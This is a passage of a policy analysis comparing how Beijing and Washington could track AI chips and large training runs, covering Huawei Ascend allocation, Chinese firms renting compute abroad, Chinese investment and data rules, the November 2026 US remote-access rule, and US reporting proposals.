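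An order to SMIC might also have limited effect. If Patel and colleagues are right that memory is the bottleneck, giving Huawei more wafers would leave it with processors it couldn't finish. Officials would then have more influence by deciding who gets CXMT's memory. Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei receives 75 percent of that memory in 2026, falling to 65 percent by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, but these shares are not known government quotas.

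Reports from 2026 mostly describe Huawei and its customers deciding what happens to finished chips. After DeepSeek released V4 in April, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba contacted Huawei about new orders for the Ascend 950, according to Capacity. Cloud companies and businesses that rent out chips did too. In the leaked investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder also described Huawei as allocating the chips.

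DeepSeek's next order was much bigger. It planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That equals about 80,000 H100e and half of Epoch AI's estimate for 950DT production in 2026. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) reported that delivery could take more than a year, because Huawei also had to serve other customers and wanted to try exporting small numbers of chips.

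By December the big internet companies still seemed to be choosing their own suppliers. Tencent was considering shifting to Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent might spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, while Alibaba planned to spend more on its own subsidiary, T-Head. ByteDance planned to develop more of its own chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

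Officials may have privately told Huawei which customers to supply first. They could easily do this without putting anything in writing, and outsiders would see only the deliveries. The shortage of Ascend chips makes such guidance powerful, because whoever controls the waiting list can decide which developer expands first. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Amanda Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C had sold out by late August, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had admitted it couldn't keep up with demand.

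### Whether allocation amounts to control

If officials told Huawei to sell a developer no more than 10,000 Ascend 950s a year, the developer could have 30,000 after three years, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s. If they worked as efficiently as H100s, the developer could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over six months. The limit would delay the run but not prevent it, and any Nvidia chips the developer also had would shorten the delay.

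Officials would also have to check how the developer used its Ascend chips. DeepSeek reportedly wants its 160,000 chips for inference, but Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind, so DeepSeek could switch to training after delivery without ordering more chips.

Chinese developers have already trained large models on Chinese chips. China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs for all stages of training a model with 285 billion parameters, according to iNews24's *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中* (2026), a Korean report that cites China's state-run Global Times. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If China Telecom's chips ran at the same fraction of their peak speed as H100s do, they could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is 20 times the draft treaty's limit, although Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real figure lower.

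The buyer may not be the user, either. A cloud company could receive 64,000 Ascends with official approval and rent them to a developer that officials had refused. Owners could also resell ordinary eight-chip servers. Huawei might find out if the new owner asked for a repair, but it has published much of CANN, the software developers use to program Ascends, so they can fix more problems themselves and may need to contact Huawei less often. A SuperPoD would be harder to resell unnoticed, because it is a single system that fills many racks.

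Huawei would have a conflict of interest as an enforcer. It trains its own Pangu models and runs a cloud business, so it competes with some of the developers whose chip supply it would be limiting. Alibaba, for example, might reasonably object to sharing detailed training plans with Huawei. Officials would also have to apply the same limits to Huawei's own clusters, where no outside customer could check its figures.

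Huawei has more political weight than most companies that officials might want to restrict. The government treats it as a national champion and reportedly shifted scarce factory capacity towards it, so a ministry that wanted to reduce its sales could meet resistance from other parts of the state. But Huawei depends on SMIC, subsidies and state-funded customers, so it would find a clear order from the top leadership very hard to refuse.

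Huawei may come to depend less on SMIC. Patel and colleagues say Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and is using a growing network of shell companies to build its own factories. They thought these factories might together produce more than SMIC in 2026. If Huawei made its own dies, officials would lose SMIC's separate count of the wafers and have to rely more on Huawei's figures. They could still inspect the factories, which are much harder to hide than a computing cluster.

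### Other Chinese chipmakers

Controlling Huawei's sales would leave much of the compute made in China uncontrolled. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei's Chinese competitors had supplied about 204,000 H100e, enough for six clusters of 32,000 H100e each.

| Chipmaker | Chips supplied | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
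| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |

Alibaba can get chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and Baidu can get them from its subsidiary Kunlunxin. The companies' accounts should show these transfers, but officials would have no outside seller's invoices to check them against. Cambricon sells to ByteDance and other customers, so its records are more useful for finding out who has the chips.

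The US rule of November 2026 may have made these chipmakers easier for Beijing to monitor. Some had been using TSMC and Samsung to make their chips. AsiaOne reported that TSMC has since suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally steered them towards much older technology. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) describes companies forming partnerships with Chinese suppliers instead. If more of their orders go to SMIC, Beijing will be able to track more of the chips from the time they are made and decide which designers get capacity.

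Some designers can avoid competing for SMIC's best production lines. MetaX links several smaller chips made with older technology, according to TrendForce, but these systems use much more electricity. Officials who missed the chips at the factory might therefore detect them from a data centre's electricity use.

Developers are also becoming less dependent on any one chipmaker. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to run SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release. iNews24 reported that FlagOS, software from a Beijing research institute, supports 35 AI chips from 21 manufacturers. But running a finished model is much easier than training a large one across thousands of chips, so a developer that Huawei refused to supply could probably find other chips for inference more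 easily than for training.

### When chips are no longer scarce

During a chip shortage, officials can limit a developer without an open ban by asking Huawei to fill other customers' orders first. The developer may never learn why its order is late. A shortage becomes a less convincing explanation for the delay once Huawei has unsold chips.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's output that year alone would be enough for at least 375 clusters, each equivalent to 32,000 H100s. Huawei and its competitors would be looking for buyers. To keep chips from a developer, officials would need to forbid every seller from supplying it and check for purchases through shell companies. That would be much easier if they had already introduced a licensing rule while chips were scarce.

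American export controls help Beijing keep its power to ration Ascend chips, because they restrict both imported chips and the equipment Chinese factories need. If Washington relaxed the controls, Chinese developers would have more sellers to choose from, and Beijing could lose much of that power. It could still tell from the factories' records how many Ascends Huawei had made.

### The growing share of Chinese-made chips

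Chinese companies already seem to dominate new sales. Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), though reliable market figures are hard to collect. Deng (2026) expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate the AI server market (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware expected Chinese chips to take nearly all of the Chinese market (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

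The share of chips in use changes more slowly, because data centres keep their old Nvidia chips for years. The table starts from ChinaTalk's estimate and assumes that Huawei adds 880,000 H100e a year from 2026 to 2028. It also assumes that owners retire the A100s, A800s, H800s and AMD's oldest chips by the end of 2028, when most would be at least five years old. In one scenario smugglers keep bringing in 312,000 H100e a year, ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025, and in the other they stop.

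| Source of chips inside China | ChinaTalk's estimate | End of 2028, smuggling continues | End of 2028, smuggling stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 3,544,000 | 3,544,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 245,000 | 245,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 1,388,000 | 452,000 |
| Share made in China | 50 percent | 68 percent | 84 percent |

This leaves out new chips from Huawei's competitors, which would raise the Chinese share, and the H200s that arrived in 2026, which would lower it slightly. Huawei's output could also fall in 2027 when its foreign memory runs out. If Huawei added only half as much each year, the Chinese share would be about 58 percent with continued smuggling and 76 percent without it.

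Officials should be able to trace most Chinese-made chips to a first buyer, so they could account for a growing part of the country's compute even if they never looked for smuggled chips. Their knowledge of the compute best suited to large training runs would improve less, because the smuggled stock would include many Blackwell B200s, each with about five times the computing power of an Ascend 950.

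## Training abroad and Beijing's reach over it

A developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in a Malaysian data centre, which don't pass through Chinese customs or use electricity from a Chinese grid company. Chinese officials therefore have to learn about that training from the Chinese company that pays for it, from the company's bank, or from people in other countries.

### Owning, leasing and renting chips abroad

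A Chinese company can have a foreign subsidiary buy chips and install them in a data centre. It can instead sign a multi-year lease with a local operator that owns the chips and runs the site, or rent chips by the hour from a cloud company, American or otherwise.

Buying is the hardest of these under American law. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in mainland China or Macau, even if the buyer operates elsewhere. Lawyers considered this more a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

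Renting was much easier until November 2026. BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies therefore typically leased data centres from non-Chinese owners, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that many of these leases run for five to seven years.

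How much a Chinese company knows about the chips it uses abroad depends on how it gets access to them. If its subsidiary owns the chips, the company should have delivery papers and serial numbers. A long-term tenant knows where the chips are, how many there are and which model they are. An hourly customer may know only the type of machine and the region, although its bills show how many hours it used.

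### Who is training abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge cited by The Irish Times. Training abroad had grown steadily since Washington restricted the H20 that April. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China.

Smaller companies go abroad too. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, and the engineers planned to bring the finished model home. At four bytes per token, 80 terabytes could hold about 20 trillion tokens of text, more than DeepSeek used to train V3, though these drives also held images and video. The case shows that a developer can move a large training set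 without sending it over a network.

The largest leases are big enough for frontier training. The table assumes eight H100s in each of the 300 servers and counts a Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100e.

| Customer | Chips | H100e | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers' employer, Malaysia | 2,400 | 2,400 | 3.3 years |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,300 | 1.5 years |
| Tencent, from a Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 34,500 | 84 days |
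| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 83,000 | 35 days |

The INF Tech and Tencent figures come from Tan, and the ByteDance figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on ByteDance's plans with a company called Aolani Cloud. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal alone provides slightly more computing power than a cluster of 32,000 H100s. ByteDance also uses the Oracle-run cluster in Johor, the largest on ChinaTalk's list.

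If DeepSeek's V4 took about 10^25 operations to pre-train, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could do that much computing in about eight weeks. Tan reports an argument that INF Tech's chips are orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model, which therefore seems overstated.

### How much Chinese companies rent

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The difference between those figures is equivalent to about 260 clusters of 32,000 H100s each.

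To get the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing the chips that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the remaining unidentified buyers reduces this to 9 million. That is the total available for anyone to rent, so Chinese companies would reach it only if they rented everything.

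The lower figure counts only leases that journalists and others have reported, but it may also include contracted chips that operators haven't installed yet. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million is similar, but both rely heavily on news reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. King also suspects that cloud companies don't give the US government a total, if they calculate one at all.

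### Chinese rules on investment, payments, data and technology

Beijing has several laws that could apply to training abroad, but it wrote them for other purposes.

Under NDRC outbound investment rules that took effect in 2018, a Chinese company that puts assets into a foreign project must file it with planning officials, or get their approval if the project is sensitive. Building a data centre would count, and the filing would describe the project's location, cost and scale. But if a foreign subsidiary pays with its own money and has no guarantee from China, a non-sensitive project has to be reported only if it involves $300 million or more. At $31,000 per chip, the subsidiary could buy about 9,700 chips without reporting them.

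An ordinary compute lease doesn't trigger these rules because it is the purchase of a service. But the definition of investment includes gaining the right to operate a foreign business, so a company that leased a whole site and ran it itself might have to file.

**Foreign exchange.** China lets companies pay for foreign services, but a bank must check the documents for any payment above $50,000, and the payer normally has to file the contract with the tax authority. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $50,000 rents one eight-chip server for 87 days, so almost any lease used for serious training would exceed the threshold. These records should include the supplier and the price. A detailed contract might also specify the chip model, but a bank checking for disguised capital flight doesn't need to know it.

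These records exist only if the money comes from China. ByteDance earns a lot abroad from TikTok, and a foreign subsidiary can pay a Malaysian operator out of those earnings. If the operator demands a guarantee from the Chinese parent, the parent must register the guarantee with the foreign-exchange administration within 15 working days of signing. Officials would then know about the debt, though not necessarily what the subsidiary was renting.

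**Data exports.** A company needs a security assessment from the CAC before it exports "important data". Under the 2024 rules, it also needs one to export ordinary personal information about more than a million people in a year. The threshold for sensitive personal information is 10,000 people. Carrying the data out on hard drives doesn't avoid the requirement. The application describes the data, the foreign recipient and the purpose, so it could reveal that a company plans to train a model abroad. The company doesn't have to provide information about chips.

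A developer can avoid the assessment by leaving such data out. Much of a language model's training text comes from public websites, though some of those pages contain personal information. The rules matter more when a company adapts a model to a client's private records. People in the industry told The Irish Times that this kind of training has to stay in China.

**Technology exports.** China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies can't export without a licence. In 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added several AI technologies to it, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis. The controls cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation. A company that runs its own code on a rented server abroad probably hasn't transferred it to anyone, but licensing the code to a foreign subsidiary might count as a transfer.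 A licence application would describe the technology and the recipient, but might not describe the computing.

Beijing's authority over the parent company lets officials summon its managers and ask for every foreign lease, including those its subsidiaries signed. Officials can do this without a transaction to trigger it, which makes it the most useful of Beijing's powers for finding out about training abroad.

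| Rule | Cluster owned by a subsidiary | Lease paid from China | Lease paid from foreign earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment | Filing, or a report from $300 million | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Foreign exchange | Record of money sent from China | Contract and payments | Only a parent's guarantee |
| Data exports | Only for personal or important data | Only for personal or important data | Only for personal or important data |
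| Technology exports | Possibly, if the parent transfers listed technology | Probably nothing | Possibly, if the parent transfers listed technology |
| Questions to the parent | Whatever officials ask for | Whatever officials ask for | Whatever officials ask for |

Suppose a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary leases 32,000 H100s in Johor for 90 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the lease costs about $207 million, which the subsidiary pays from foreign earnings. If the developer trains on public text and doesn't guarantee the lease, it could probably complete a training run of 10^26 operations without filing anything in China.

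The CAC might learn afterwards where a model was trained, if the developer filed the model and the CAC's form asks for the servers' location, as Peking University's form does.

### What the Manus order shows about Beijing's reach

Beijing undid the sale of the start-up Manus to Meta. Manus had already moved to Singapore, so it was better able to resist than most Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

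When the commerce ministry first said it would examine the deal, it mentioned China's laws on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. But the April 2026 order to undo the sale came from the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment in China. Officials apparently treated an American company's purchase of a Singapore-based one as foreign investment in China because Manus had started there.

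That power would be hard to apply to a compute lease, because a lease involves no investment in China. But Beijing also barred the founders from leaving China, and officials could put the same pressure on a developer's managers to end a lease or stop a training run, whatever the legal basis. They wouldn't need the Malaysian operator's help, since the developer's engineers can stop the job remotely.

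Beijing could pressure ByteDance and Alibaba more easily than Manus. Both companies have their headquarters, senior managers and much of their revenue in China, and they need Beijing's permission to import Nvidia chips. A start-up with no Chinese customers and founders who had moved abroad permanently would be much harder to influence, especially if the founders refused to travel to Beijing.

### Who abroad has the records

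The data centre operator has the most detailed records but may not know who the final user is. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL would know about the building and its power use, while Speedmatrix would know about the chips and the customer.

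The Malaysian government seems to know less. In November 2026 it was considering a law that would require companies planning data centres to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they would bring in, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). This suggests it doesn't yet collect this information systematically. Malaysia introduced controls on the movement of American AI chips in 2025, but those are more useful for catching re-exports than for identifying remote users.

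Nvidia knows its direct customers and can inspect some of their sites. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company more than halved its list of approved Asian buyers in the summer of 2026 and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Even so, Nvidia may not know who rents the chips.

US law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer clouds in other countries for this reason. If a Chinese company does use an American cloud, Washington might know more about that use than Beijing does, unless Beijing asks the Chinese company.

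Beijing could get most of the same information by requiring parent companies to report all foreign computing contracts and submit their monthly bills. Checking the reports would be harder, because Chinese inspectors can't enter a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's permission, and a parent company could leave out a lease that a foreign subsidiary paid for. An agreement with Washington could help, because American licence records might reveal leases that the parent company omitted.

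### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule restricting remote access to GPUs, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to any data centre outside the United States that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

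The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equated 790 million TPP with about 50,000 H100s. At that rate the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 330 B200s. BIS adds up the computing power of sites networked to work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings.

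Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators that plan to buy more American chips. An operator with all the chips it needs might keep its Chinese customers without a licence, at least until it needed replacements.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly and that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the remote-access restrictions. The exemption for recommendation systems could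 help ByteDance, but it would also give a company a reason to describe training as recommendation work.

The rule seems not to cover data centres in the United States. Selling chips to an American company for domestic use isn't an export, and Tan noted in May that BIS had few tools for restricting remote access to those chips. A Chinese developer might still be able to rent them if it found a willing supplier and accepted the risk of American surveillance.

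### Nvidia's limit, the rush for capacity and Malaysia's response

Nvidia had started restricting Chinese customers before the rule came out. It told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The instruction was verbal and applied to new contracts, and it was unclear whether it was binding, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026). A partner with 100,000 chips could still have rented 49,000 to Chinese customers. But partners would have to identify their Chinese customers to follow the limit, and Nvidia could ask them for that information.

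Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity before the rule. Days before it, a major Chinese cloud company was discussing whether to secure Nvidia chips abroad, and smaller AI developers were considering approaching suppliers in Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). It is unclear how many companies signed contracts in time.

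By late November, some chip sellers were reportedly refusing to supply smaller cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). That is much stricter than either Nvidia's 49 percent limit or the BIS threshold. Sellers may have decided that the business didn't justify the work of checking every customer's ownership.

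Malaysia chose to cooperate with the US rules on AI chips. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre companies to comply and said the government would inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's investment agency was assigned to tell operators not to host or serve them.

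Investors had already become cautious. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled by 13 November. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian project, who said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess about data centres that operators have yet to build, so we can infer little from it about the chips Chinese companies already use.

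### Whether training would return to China

The largest training runs are the most likely to return to China. A developer would need 42 separate data centres to match a cluster of 32,000 H100s while staying below the American threshold. BIS would count the data centres together if the developer linked them into a single system, but without fast links, ordinary training across them would be slow. The 760 H100s in a single lease would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

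Beijing could also offer these developers chips. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November. If Beijing admitted them and Nvidia agreed to deliver those it still owned, they would replace nearly 60 percent of the remote computing in ChinaTalk's estimate. Developers would then need the NDRC's approval for the chips and a Chinese grid connection to run them, which would give officials far more information than a lease in Johor does. Companies that bought Huawei chips instead would appear in Huawei's sales records.

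Smuggled chips are another substitute. Black-market prices for servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, rose to $2.8 million as foreign rentals became harder to get, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The increase may mean some customers switched to smuggled chips, but a supply shortage could also have raised prices. If training moved to smuggled chips in China, a large cluster would at least show up in Chinese electricity records.

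Smaller jobs could easily stay abroad. Chips leased just below the threshold could pass the draft treaty's limit, 10^24 operations, within 38 days. Reinforcement learning is also easier to divide than pre-training, because small groups of chips in different countries can generate the model's answers and send them to a central cluster. A developer could therefore pre-train a model in China and do much of the later training through small foreign leases.

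Some companies may also hide their ownership. According to the Wall Street Journal, the employer of the engineers with the hard drives first rented through a Singapore subsidiary, then set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore parent. This structure makes it harder for an American exporter to see that the customer is Chinese. It also makes the lease harder for Beijing to find, because the contract and payments may no longer name a company Chinese officials know.

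The November rule will therefore probably make it easier for Beijing to see the largest training runs, but harder to see what remains abroad. This would clearly help Beijing enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, because a run of that size needs a large cluster, but it could make a limit of 10^24 harder to enforce, because a few hundred rented chips would be enough to break it.

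## Whether Beijing or Washington sees its own compute better

The United States has much more AI compute than China, and American companies design most of the world's AI chips. But the federal government has no equivalent of China's 2025 census of computing facilities, and no American agency appears to publish a national total like the one MIIT announces every quarter. To learn about the chips in the country, federal officials would have to start with records that companies, utilities, local governments and outside researchers keep for their own purposes.

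### What Washington can look up

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are listed companies, so they must tell investors how much they spend on equipment and what large leases they have signed. They can face fraud charges if they lie. The market is also concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google making up about 84 percent of the American cloud offering in late 2024, according to Jernite and colleagues. But company accounts are in dollars and usually combine chips with other equipment and American sites with foreign ones.

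Nvidia's sales records are more precise, because they show who bought which chips. Epoch AI traced most of the world's leading AI chips to their owners without those records. That left about 3.4 million chips outside China, which Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Nvidia could presumably identify many of those buyers, but its records wouldn't cover the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

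Sales records are less useful for counting the chips in the United States. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore, where many customers are billed, but shipped less than 2 percent there. Knowing that Microsoft owns a chip also doesn't establish whether the chip is in Virginia or Ireland.

In the United States, local records cover data center buildings but rarely the chips inside them. To build the 51-megawatt cluster there, a developer would normally need zoning approval and building permits from a city or county, a contract with a utility, and a state air permit for its backup generators. Many of these documents are public, and they give the address and the size of the generators. But they are spread across thousands of local governments and about 3,000 utilities, and developers often apply through shell companies to keep their plans private.

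Epoch AI, an outside research group, finds candidate sites in public reports, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. The images can show the cooling equipment that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. A government with access to utility records and Nvidia's files should be able to find many more sites.

### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

For just over a year, Washington did require developers to report. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training very large models or operating very large clusters. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and that September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024).

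The proposed rule would have required companies to email BIS every quarter about any training run of more than 10^26 operations and any cluster they were acquiring or building with fast internal links and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. These reports would also have covered plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, security and safety tests, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The executive order also required cluster owners to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

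The 32,000-chip cluster would have been too small to report. Reaching the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, and twice as many at 16-bit speed. BIS would have had to learn about the cluster from the developer's report of the training run.

Under the quarterly schedule, a developer could also have finished a run by the time it had to notify BIS. One that decided on 16 April to start a 90-day run immediately would have finished on 15 July, the day its next notification was due. Most developers plan such expensive runs further ahead, so BIS would usually have had months of warning. China has no published rule that would give its officials the same warning.

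BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. At the growth rate Emberson estimates, world AI computing capacity has grown roughly elevenfold in the two years since, so the same thresholds would now cover many more companies.

The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The survey shows that BIS can use these powers on AI companies, but Congress has to renew this part of the Act periodically, and the law requires a link to national defence. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule.

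A second plan was to get information from cloud companies. The 2023 order called for them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers, because officials would not otherwise have learned about a domestic developer renting the same chips. Commerce proposed the customer-identification rule in January 2024 but appears never to have issued a final version. The department still could, since part of the plan goes back to an order that Trump signed in January 2021.

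### American rules in late 2026

Federal oversight of frontier developers is now mostly voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing powerful models. The framework includes a review period before release and classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration has since completed the framework.

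By its own terms, the order doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Congress or another order could still require reports, because a duty to report isn't a licence. Taking part in the order's framework may become an industry norm, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But the framework mainly deals with what a model can do, so officials could test a new model thoroughly without learning how many chips trained it or where those chips were.

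State laws come closer to covering compute. California and New York both regulate frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish certain information when they release a model. The largest must also publish a safety plan. The law doesn't require developers to say how much compute they used or where. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

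In the second half of 2026, no federal rule required developers to report large training runs in the United States, although other federal proposals were pending. The FRONTIER Act could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

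### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill that would do most to track chips, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips before a company exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, according to a version published by the House Rules Committee (2025). It doesn't cover chips in the United States. If Congress passed that version, the US government could know more about the location of chips abroad than of chips at home.

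Commerce could choose among several methods. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates in which American companies state that all their chips are accounted for, and signals between the chip and a trusted server. A certificate is much weaker evidence than a signal because it depends on the company's honesty.

Industry groups and lawmakers disagree about whether such tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written confirmation, and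 Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

A House committee passed the bill in March. In July it was one of three chip bills expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that negotiations were continuing in mid-November, with a final text expected in December. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a dishonest owner might have time to move chips before the auditors arrived. Commerce would also have up to a year to start requiring the tracking methods.

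### Few owners or strong powers

Washington may have the clearer view, partly because a small number of companies own most of the large clusters in the United States. These companies buy their chips legally, and many promote them to investors. They have no reason to hide chips from a census, whereas a Chinese owner of smuggled H100s does. Reporters, local residents and researchers also watch American data centres closely and can publish what they find.

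A single well-targeted request could therefore produce a nearly complete list of owners. The same request in China would miss some smuggled chips. It would also miss many chips that Chinese companies use abroad, although the comparison here covers only chips in each government's own country.

The case for Beijing is that it can collect data without waiting for companies to volunteer it. It has already held a census, it owns the grid companies, and it can summon the founders of all the leading developers. Chinese law also invalidates local rules that contradict national ones, as Jernite and colleagues explain, so Beijing can impose one reporting system without the kind of conflict American states have with the federal government over AI law. Washington would need a new rule or order to collect the same data regularly, and companies could challenge it in court.

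Washington has some influence over individual companies. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Jernite and colleagues argue that the government can also pressure developers through contracts and national security designations, and that pressure on one or two developers can affect the whole industry. But an export licence controls who may receive a model abroad, and no federal law appears to let an official stop a training run in the United States because of its size.

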